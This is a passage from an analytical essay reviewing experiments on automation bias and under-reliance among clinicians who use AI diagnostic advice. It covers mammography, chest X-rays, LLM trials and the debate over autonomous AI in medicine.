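The citations seem to have mattered a good deal. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The citations may not have caused this difference, because physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have read the passages generously. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations, and they acknowledge that an experiment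 would have to do so to show cause and effect.

Switching rates also vary widely between studies. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) includes another dermatology experiment, in which professionals' accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9% when the AI gave them wrong advice. On average, they kept a correct answer against wrong advice 85% of the time, but gave up a wrong answer for correct advice only 10% of the time. They changed their answers much less often than Chanda's physicians, whether the advice was right or wrong.

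In the same work, non-experts did a task about art. Those who better resisted misleading advice were less accurate when the advice was correct. It looks as if some people resist advice whether or not it is correct. The corresponding associations in dermatology were weaker.

Per case, correct advice can improve accuracy more than wrong advice reduces it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback.

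### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known experiment with planted errors is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for classifying findings on breast images, and doctors use the category to help decide what to do next for the patient. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

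| Experience | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers did much better than the others but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that tends to cause needless alarm and further tests. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group had only five members, so its accuracy figure is rough.

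Sánchez calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Wrong suggestions clearly went with wrong answers, but the size of the bias is uncertain because the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported. If the inexperienced readers would have been right 65% of the time without AI, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45. If they would have been right only 50% of the time, wrong suggestions lowered it by about 30 points.

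If the AI's wrong advice did no harm, these radiologists would be right only one time in five when reading alone, which is hard to believe unless the 12 mammograms were exceptionally difficult. So Dratsch and colleagues did find automation bias, and probably a lot of it. But their figures don't apply to an ordinary clinic, as Sánchez also argues, because the AI was simulated and was wrong on 30% of the main set.

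Taib, Partridge and colleagues added the missing unaided round in *Automation bias in action*. They tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported the results in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers read the cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the program missed.

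On those 14 cancers, median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. Case difficulty can't explain these omission errors, because the same readers saw the same mammograms both times. Memory can't easily explain them either, since remembering a case should have helped in the second round. The readers looked at these images slightly less intently with the program, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, but that difference seems too small to account for so many missed cancers. They may have seen the suspicious area and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it.

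False marks seem to have had the opposite effect and helped the readers. On the 14 mammograms where the program raised a false alarm, specificity rose from 21% without the program to 39% with it. One of the normal mammograms suggests why. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the program, but only two did when they used the program. The program had put three marks on the image, but its highest suspicion score was 35 out of 100, which may have reassured a reader who was already worried. The researchers counted the marks as wrong advice, although for such a reader the advice was good.

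In a third mammography study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations with an AI's real suggestions, but secretly shifted 30% of the suggested categories by one step. Readers who saw the AI's suggestion first followed the altered category in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it only after reading the mammogram themselves, it led them to abandon a correct first impression in 61 of 180 cases (34%). Half of the examinations showed cancer, far more than in screening, and the researchers say their figures are not estimates of how often this happens in practice.

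### Qazi's trial of ChatGPT

LLMs give doctors a whole argument, whereas a radiologist who follows a wrong BI-RADS category accepts only a single label. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in the technology would recognise a bad argument. Their randomised trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

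Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half could see the unmodified recommendations, and the other half could see recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the vignettes. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's public registration, describes a plan to give participants points for naming three plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. A participant who chose a wrong diagnosis could therefore still get some credit for reasoning well about the alternatives.

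Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. On the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. Scores also varied more among physicians offered the flawed set, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7, as expected if only some answers went badly wrong.

The raw gap in the main score is 11.6 points, but the trial's headline result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. An adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that accounts for other factors that affect the scores. Random assignment balances the groups on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, one group can easily be stronger by chance. If the physicians in the group given flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others with the same advice, that advantage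 would hide part of the damage, and the true effect would be 11.6 + 2.4 = 14.0 points. The adjustment raised the estimate, as one would expect from such an imbalance. Since the raw gap lies well inside the confidence interval, using either figure leads to much the same conclusion.

Both figures probably understate the effect of the flawed advice, because they average over all six vignettes and only three contained it. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three vignettes with unaltered advice, it averaged about 62% on the three flawed ones, where the raw gap was 23 points instead of 11.6. Physicians who never opened the recommendations couldn't be misled by them, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger still.

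No group in the trial worked without AI. The gap in scores between physicians given correct advice and those given flawed advice therefore combines the harm from the errors with the lost benefit of good advice, and the trial can't separate the two. If the physicians would have scored 75% alone, the flawed advice lowered their scores by less than two points and the error-free advice raised them by about ten. If they would have scored 84% alone, the errors account for nearly the whole gap. The trial shows that the quality of an LLM's advice strongly affects trained physicians' diagnoses. Its conclusion that the errors did this "by inducing automation bias" is plausible, but testing it would require a group working without AI.

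The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. The training may still have helped, because everyone in the trial had it and untrained physicians might have done worse. Qazi's group has since tested a behavioural nudge as a further safeguard, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Would a human consultant's mistake do the same harm?

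Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have raised a different objection to Qazi's trial, arguing that wrong information from a human consultant also harms a doctor's reasoning. If that explains the result, the trial shows that misinformed doctors reason badly, which few people doubted, but it doesn't show anything specific to AI.

A simple trial could separate the two explanations. Two groups of physicians would receive the same wrong recommendations, one group told that they came from an LLM and the other that they came from an experienced colleague, while a third group worked alone. If only the information matters, both advised groups should do worse than the unaided group by the same amount. If physicians give machines special deference, the LLM group should do worse than the colleague group.

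Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run the central part of this comparison with X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and gave each participant eight chest X-rays with written findings and a proposed diagnosis. The advice was accurate for six X-rays and wrong for two. Human experts had written all of it, but half of the participants believed that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the rest believed that it came from a radiologist called Dr. S. Johnson. Both sources were described as performing on a par with experts in the field.

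Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians performed 38% better. Whether they thought the advice came from an AI made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both of the X-rays that came with wrong advice. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had written it, but they still followed it.

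These results support Zwaan and her colleagues, though not conclusively. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the labels. It also had no unaided group. Gaube and colleagues scored generously, marking physicians correct whenever they rejected a wrong diagnosis, whatever alternative they proposed.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether the source of advice matters. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials but only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. The palliative-care clinicians in the trial by Bruun and colleagues also gave identical advice more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm rather than a colleague, although they had been told about the algorithm's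 record but not the colleague's. However, the false labels that Vinas and colleagues used misled members of the public even when the labels were not attributed to an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the question as unsettled, which seems right.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) is a weaker counterexample than it appears. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses for patients with sepsis. For some patients, each doctor saw an AI's suggestion, for others the doses that fellow doctors had prescribed, and for the rest no advice. The AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by a statistically significant 90 ml an hour on average, while the colleagues' doses moved it by 70 ml, which was not significant. But the two effects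 are close. The colleagues' doses also differed in size from the AI's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the advice's source.

No trial seems to have run the full comparison with an LLM's written reasoning, so Zwaan's objection to Qazi's trial remains unanswered for now. The objection applies only to the explanation for the harm, since a patient with an undiagnosed clot is still harmed even if a human consultant could have misled the doctor in the same way.

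Trials that change only the label on a piece of advice show whether doctors defer to machines as such, but even a perfect one would miss the other differences between consultants and software. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague only after reviewing the case themselves, and can then discuss it with them. Decision support may show its answer before the doctor has formed a view. If that timing causes errors, software could do more harm than consultants even though doctors respond the same way to the same advice under either label.

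### What a vignette leaves out

All of these experiments measure how people respond to a suggestion in an artificial setting. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers depend too heavily on such measures. In these experiments, researchers usually assume that the clinician and the AI perform the same task and that the clinician either accepts or rejects the AI's result. In practice, a doctor may follow only part of a recommendation or use the software for something else, such as explaining a decision to a colleague.

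Sivaraman and colleagues' most telling criticism is that vignette studies end at the diagnosis, but even an incorrect AI diagnosis can prompt tests or an early follow-up that help the patient. Suppose an LLM persuades the breathless man's doctor that he has pneumonia. A vignette study would count that as a harmful switch. In an emergency department, the doctor might start antibiotics but still order a scan because of his swollen calf, and the scan would find the clot. A count of wrong diagnoses may therefore overstate the harm.

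These experiments may also understate automation bias. A participant with six vignettes and nothing else to do has more time to check the advice than a doctor with a full waiting room. Planted errors are also far more common than errors could be in a usable product. In Qazi's study, the group given flawed advice saw errors in half of its vignettes, which gave an alert physician plenty of chances to become suspicious. Rarer errors should affect fewer patients in total, but each one may be more likely to go unnoticed.

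In the invented example, the clinician was right and the AI was wrong in 80 cases, and she made harmful switches in 16 of them, a rate of 20%. A better AI might leave only 20 such cases. If she became less watchful and her rate doubled to 40%, she would make 8 harmful switches, half as many as before. A trial that reported only her switching rate would show her getting worse.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation in which doctors prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, then saw an AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). That figure includes both good and bad changes, but the task was more realistic than agreeing or disagreeing with a diagnosis, because the doctors had to choose a dose.

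Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance, but they want researchers to place the AI at the point where clinicians would use it in their real work, and to let radiologists, for example, write their diagnosis in their own words. That would make the results harder to score.

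## When clinicians reject advice that is right

The physicians who used CORA got far more cases wrong by rejecting its correct answers than by accepting its wrong ones. Most warnings about AI in medicine are about doctors accepting bad advice, and under-reliance gets less attention, partly because it is harder to detect. If a doctor dismisses a correct alert and sends home a man with a clot, the error looks like any missed diagnosis made without AI.

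An experiment that gives only correct advice can show clinicians rejecting it. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians looked for pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that can make it collapse, and then saw the output of an AI that was always right. When they had initially missed a subtle pneumothorax, the AI's alert led them to order a CT scan in about two-thirds of cases. In the other third, they ordered no scan despite the correct warning. The orders were hypothetical, and because the AI made no mistakes, a physician who followed it blindly would have appeared to perform perfectly.

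### What suspicion costs

Warning clinicians against over-reliance works if it makes them better at telling wrong advice from right. If it only makes them less willing to change their minds, they also lose the benefit of good advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a warning that halved both switching rates would prevent 8 harmful switches and 30 helpful ones, lowering the clinician's score from 844 to 822.

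Whether general suspicion of the AI helps depends on how often the AI is right when the clinician is wrong, and how often the reverse is true. In the CORA experiment, these were 171 and 48 cases. To improve overall accuracy, a warning would therefore have had to cut the harmful switching rate by more than 3.6 percentage points for every point it cut from the helpful rate. As an AI improves relative to its users, the first number grows and the second shrinks, so indiscriminate suspicion does more harm.

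A doctor may under-rely on AI for several reasons. She may distrust advice because an algorithm produced it, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and they often use it to explain under-reliance. She may also be so sure of her own answer that she would have ignored a colleague too, or she may have asked the AI a poor question and got nothing useful back. The results of one of the best-known trials of an LLM in diagnosis are consistent with all of these explanations.

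### GPT-4 and the missing sixteen points

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, much as in Qazi's later trial.

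The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial found no clear benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without AI, but the interval was wide (2 to 30) because the researchers had run the model only three times on the same six cases.

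Physicians with access to GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone, and Goh and colleagues favour prompting as the explanation. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while the physicians got no training, and 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had previously used an LLM less than once a month or not at all. If this is right, many of the physicians never saw the answer the model could have given, and the remedy is training or a ready-made prompt.

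The physicians may also have seen good answers from the model and rejected them. The trial is often cited as evidence of doctors overruling a better machine, and it may be, but it can't show how often this happened, because nobody recorded what the physicians thought before they consulted the model.

Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. Physicians earned points for listing findings for and against each of three diagnoses, and a blank earned nothing. A doctor who recognised the disease at once and wrote only two lines would score lower than a model that filled in every box. That difference in thoroughness would be less worrying than a difference in diagnosis. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a correct answer compared with physicians without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

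A second trial did record answers before and after physicians consulted the AI. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, describing tiredness and breathlessness after a walk. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, consulted GPT-4 after each, and could then revise their answers. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

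These physicians were willing to change their minds. On the first question, about what to do next, only 12% initially chose the correct answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most preferred a stress test within two or three days. Much of the later improvement came on this question, where every physician read the same prepared GPT-4 response, so the advice did not depend on how well they wrote prompts. That fits the prompting explanation for the earlier trial, although this question also had the most room for improvement.

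The evidence is still limited. All the questions concerned chest pain, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from the second look itself. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it received text stating that the ECG was abnormal, while the physicians had to spot the abnormality in the tracing. Goh and colleagues argue that this mattered little, since the patient's risk score fell in the same category either way. They also cite a separate trial on treatment decisions, in which an LLM improved physicians' performance, but not beyond that of the LLM alone.

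### One signal with two labels

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested whether doctors discount advice because it comes from an AI. They kept the advice the same and changed its stated source. In the study, 372 Danish primary care physicians each read six vignettes about patients who might have a urinary tract infection, and estimated the probability of infection before and after seeing a positive or negative result. Half were told that the result came from an AI tool, and the others that it came from a dipstick, a cheap urine test they use all the time.

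Under both labels, the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2, and a negative result has a ratio of 20/60, or 1/3. A physician who starts at a probability of 50% should go up to 67% after a positive result and down to 25% after a negative one.

Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points for the dipstick and by 7.6 points (41%) less for the AI. Much of this difference came from physicians who ignored the AI almost completely. About 34% of the AI group moved their estimates by less than three points in most of their vignettes, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. Physicians hadn't overrated the dipstick either, since their average guess of its accuracy before the experiment was slightly lower than the figures they were then given.

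Some of this apparent algorithm aversion may have been reasonable. Huang and colleagues treat the two results as equally informative because their sensitivity and specificity match. But they told physicians that the AI used the patient's medical history as well as the dipstick result, and the vignette had already listed the patient's age, other illnesses and prescriptions. A physician who had allowed for those facts in her first estimate should give less weight to a prediction partly based on them, just as the breathless man's doctor should discount a flag based on her own notes. The overlap doesn't justify ignoring the tool altogether, because the tool also used a dipstick result and old records that she hadn't seen.

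It also doesn't fit how the physicians handled positive and negative results. They responded to a positive AI result about as strongly as Bayes' rule requires, but much too weakly to a negative one. With the dipstick, they correctly treated a negative result as more informative than a positive one. They seem to have known from experience that a dipstick is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one, but not to have worked out from the AI's identical figures that the same was true of it. As a result, they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

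In a second stage, the physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so the dipstick should have added nothing, but they updated almost exactly as much as physicians who believed the two were independent. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had made the same mistake with X-rays. Doctors can therefore give too little weight to an AI result when they see it alone, and still count the evidence behind it twice when they see both.

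Huang and colleagues asked physicians what had influenced them. Those who used the AI tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it, while those who ignored it tended to express general scepticism or complain that they couldn't see how it worked. None mentioned legal liability. The two groups were similar in age, sex and the quality of their antibiotic prescribing, but physicians who ignored the AI more often came from clinics that relied on phone consultations and made less use of video, email and microscopy.

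The Danish result seems to conflict with the trial by Bruun and colleagues, in which palliative-care clinicians gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, but the two studies made different comparisons. Bruun's clinicians were choosing between an algorithm and a colleague's opinion about something everyone finds hard to predict, while the Danish physicians compared an unfamiliar program with a test they had used for years. Doctors may prefer whatever they already know how to interpret, rather than dislike algorithms as such. Familiarity would then reduce the aversion, as it did for the radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham followed.

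### The argument for removing the physician

If doctors often reject correct advice from AI, a hospital might get better results by letting the AI work without them. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, made this argument in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their essay, "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?", predicts that AI working alone could be ready for some and perhaps many medical workflows by 2030.

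The argument starts from the claim that LLMs already surpass physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing several chronic diseases. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In one of the less fair comparisons, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

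The essay next claims that a physician's supervision makes a superior AI worse. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that people and AI did better together when the people were better on their own, but that adding a person to a better AI reduced its performance. The essay attributes the harm from supervision to algorithm aversion and to deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after working with automation. It says algorithm aversion appears in roughly 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts.

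A competent reviewer can reduce accuracy by overriding correct answers. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a doctor who reviews its answers corrects two of the five errors. If she also overrides two of the 95 correct answers, or about 2%, accuracy stays the same. If the AI improves to 99 in 100 and she still corrects 40% of its errors, her review lowers accuracy once she overrides more than about 0.4% of its correct answers. Few people are that disciplined, and she gets no signal about which of her objections are mistaken.

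The evidence for this in medicine is weaker than the arithmetic. The essay also relies on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics quotes as finding that physician-AI teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. This shows no benefit from the pairing, but it does not show harm. The essay's authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

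### The replies

In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, the chief executive of the AMA, said that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. But this preference doesn't show that patients do better when doctors have final authority.

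Whyte's more substantial objection is that many of the studies behind the essay are simulations and did not blind the people judging the results (TecnoAndroid, *IA autonoma in medicina*). Emanuel answers that the essay is a forecast and that ChatGPT is less than four years old.

Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes the objection about simulations more precise. He accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may then get in its way. But in a vignette, somebody has already asked the questions, examined the patient and left out what doesn't matter. Patients usually don't know which details matter, so Wachter doubts that an AI would get the same facts from them. He cites an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which an AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case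 than when it received the vignette.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler responded in a piece that Wachter (2026) published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They point out that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on somebody else's symptoms. A participant might read that the patient had the worst headache of his life, a warning sign of bleeding in the brain, and type only that he had a bad headache. They argue that the real patient would not have played it down. This is a fair criticism of the study, though real patients play down symptoms too, a habit the actor in the chest-pain video portrayed when he said it was probably no big deal.

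Stronger evidence comes from a study by Zeltzer of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to that recommendation then made their own. On average, the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The study is much closer to practice than a vignette, but the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, let alone considered and rejected them.

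Newer systems also weaken the objection about curated facts. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes MIRA, a German system that takes the history and orders tests itself inside a simulated hospital record. On 311 emergency cases, it reached the documented diagnosis 87.8% of the time, against 78.1% for four experienced specialists under the same conditions. MIRA had to find the facts, but human staff had already collected them, since the patient was another AI program answering from a real patient's record. Wachter himself now expects AI to learn to make sense of a messy case, and disagrees only about how much else physicians contribute.

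Sumant Ranji, another physician, asks whether better performance on these tasks makes patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where LLM-based decision support improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. This result is a good reason to demand trials that measure patients' health, but a weak argument for keeping physicians in charge. Clinicians made the decisions in that trial, and Emanuel could reply that they may have made poor use of the AI's advice.

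Accuracy figures also give a missed cold the same weight as a missed clot, which can kill the patient. If the two errors the reviewing doctor corrects are each ten times as harmful as the ones she introduces, she can override 20 of the AI's 95 correct answers before she does more harm than good. The same reasoning can also favour the AI if its errors are milder than hers. Reviewers who didn't know whether a recommendation came from MIRA or a doctor found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's plans, and MIRA missed no patient who needed admission. Comparisons of an AI working alone with one supervised by a doctor should therefore weight errors by the harm they do.

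The last reply concerns unexpected failures. The oncologist Vinay Prasad grants that doctors may override AI and make outcomes worse, but a long unsigned critique posted beneath his essay argues that the studies don't show one of physicians' jobs, which is to check that the record is true. The critique describes a live medical record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening, and an experiment in which LLMs repeated or elaborated on a planted false detail in 50% to 82% of their outputs. In a vignette the facts are already correct, so a physician has no such errors to catch and can only interfere.

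That is a strong criticism of what the trials measure, but it assumes that a physician who is there to catch strange failures will catch them. This is doubtful because people who monitor automation tend to miss rare failures. A hospital could also look for these failures in other ways, such as automatically checking records for contradictions or having doctors examine a random sample of cases from scratch.

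### Four zones

A physician's review could help with one task and do harm in another, but both sides of this dispute tend to argue about medicine as a whole. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who questioned what Qazi's trial had shown about automation bias, divide clinical work into four zones: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. To assign a task to a zone, a hospital would have to know the accuracy of clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases, with serious errors counted separately.

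A task is human-dominant if clinicians working alone do it better than the AI does, and the AI's advice doesn't improve their results. Feeling the breathless man's calf for swelling and tenderness is plausibly one such task, because an LLM can't physically examine him. Taking his history is a weaker candidate, because expert physicians rated Google's AMIE system well above doctors at history-taking in simulated consultations.

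Adjusting insulin doses may be AI-dominant. The JAMA essay cites a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. To justify leaving the physician out, however, a trial would also need a group in which physicians reviewed the AI's doses, to show whether their review prevented dangerous doses or only delayed good ones.

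Hybrid review suits tasks in which the clinician and the AI make different mistakes. In the pneumothorax experiment, the AI found leaks that emergency physicians had missed, and the physicians could have used their knowledge of the patient to judge whether a scan was worthwhile. The most important measurement here is how much their errors overlap, because a second reading doesn't help if both miss the same faint leaks, however accurate each reader is on average.

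In disagreement resolution, a conflict between the clinician and the AI triggers a further step. If the doctor thinks a patient has pneumonia and the LLM suggests a clot, the hospital might require a scan or ask a second doctor. Before choosing that step, the hospital needs to know who is usually right when the two disagree. In the CORA experiment, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first in 219 decisions, and CORA was right in 78% of them. A second doctor who picked the right side less often than that would do worse than always siding with CORA. A scan that settles the question would do better than either, but the hospital would have to count how many extra scans these disagreements led to.

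These measurements go out of date when the software changes. In 2023, GPT-4 consistently advised sending the patient in the chest-pain video to the emergency department. When Goh and colleagues put the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days, the wrong answer most physicians had first given.

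## Experience, training and the loss of unaided skill

Clinicians gain experience, take courses and may lose skills they stop practising, and any of these changes could affect how many of an AI's errors they catch.

### Laypeople, students and physicians

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, compared people much further apart in knowledge. It tested 623 laypeople, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians.

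The laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, both with and without a prediction from an AI image program. The prediction was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and a confidence figure. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by an LLM. The LLM only wrote a justification for whatever the image program had predicted, including the two wrong answers.

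When the AI was right, its prediction raised laypeople's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on its own and by 13.4 points with an LLM explanation. When the AI was wrong, its prediction lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points on its own and by 21.1 points with an explanation. The fluent explanations therefore made laypeople follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and laypeople trusted them even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. The explanations still helped on average, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same size, predictions with LLM explanations would do laypeople more harm than good once the AI's accuracy fell below about 61%.

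The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports Xu's explanation that experts check the AI's reasons against what they already know, while less experienced users treat those reasons as part of the evidence.

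That is plausible, but the physicians' result is weak support for it. They were right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. They saw about 380 wrong predictions in total, and at that rate they would have been right on their own in only about 44 of those cases. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis was over-relying on it, but her score stayed the same.

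The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). Participants with less expertise in skin disease also tended to defer more, separately from the difference between students and physicians.

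This label also applies to people who are simply bad at the task. Someone who ignored the AI but had only an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time, and so appear deferential. The same problem affects Zewe's report, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the most deferential users were the least accurate without AI. Among laypeople, the deferential group scored 65.8% alone and the rest 72.5%. Xu and colleagues conclude that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but defining deference this way guarantees some of that correlation.

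LLM explanations did improve how well the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. For laypeople, an LLM explanation of a wrong prediction made the match worse.

Doctors also need time to apply what they know. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave the AI more weight when a countdown was running, although their knowledge of tumour cells was the same.

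### Students who read wrong explanations

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training to three groups of 37. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions about written cases. One group had no AI, one read correct LLM explanations, and one read explanations that sounded authoritative but were flawed.

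The misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy compared with no AI, while the correct ones brought no significant gain. Because one group worked without AI, this trial can attribute the harm to the misleading explanations, which Qazi's trial could not do. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports that students also became more confident with AI, and that those who read misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. A student in that position would not feel the doubt that might prompt her to ask for help.

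Da Teng concludes in an EndoAI report (2026) that the harm from AI falsehoods in this setting is "more potent and robust" than the benefit of correct guidance. The evidence supports the harm well. But with 37 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and other trials have found one. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both students without one and the LLM alone.

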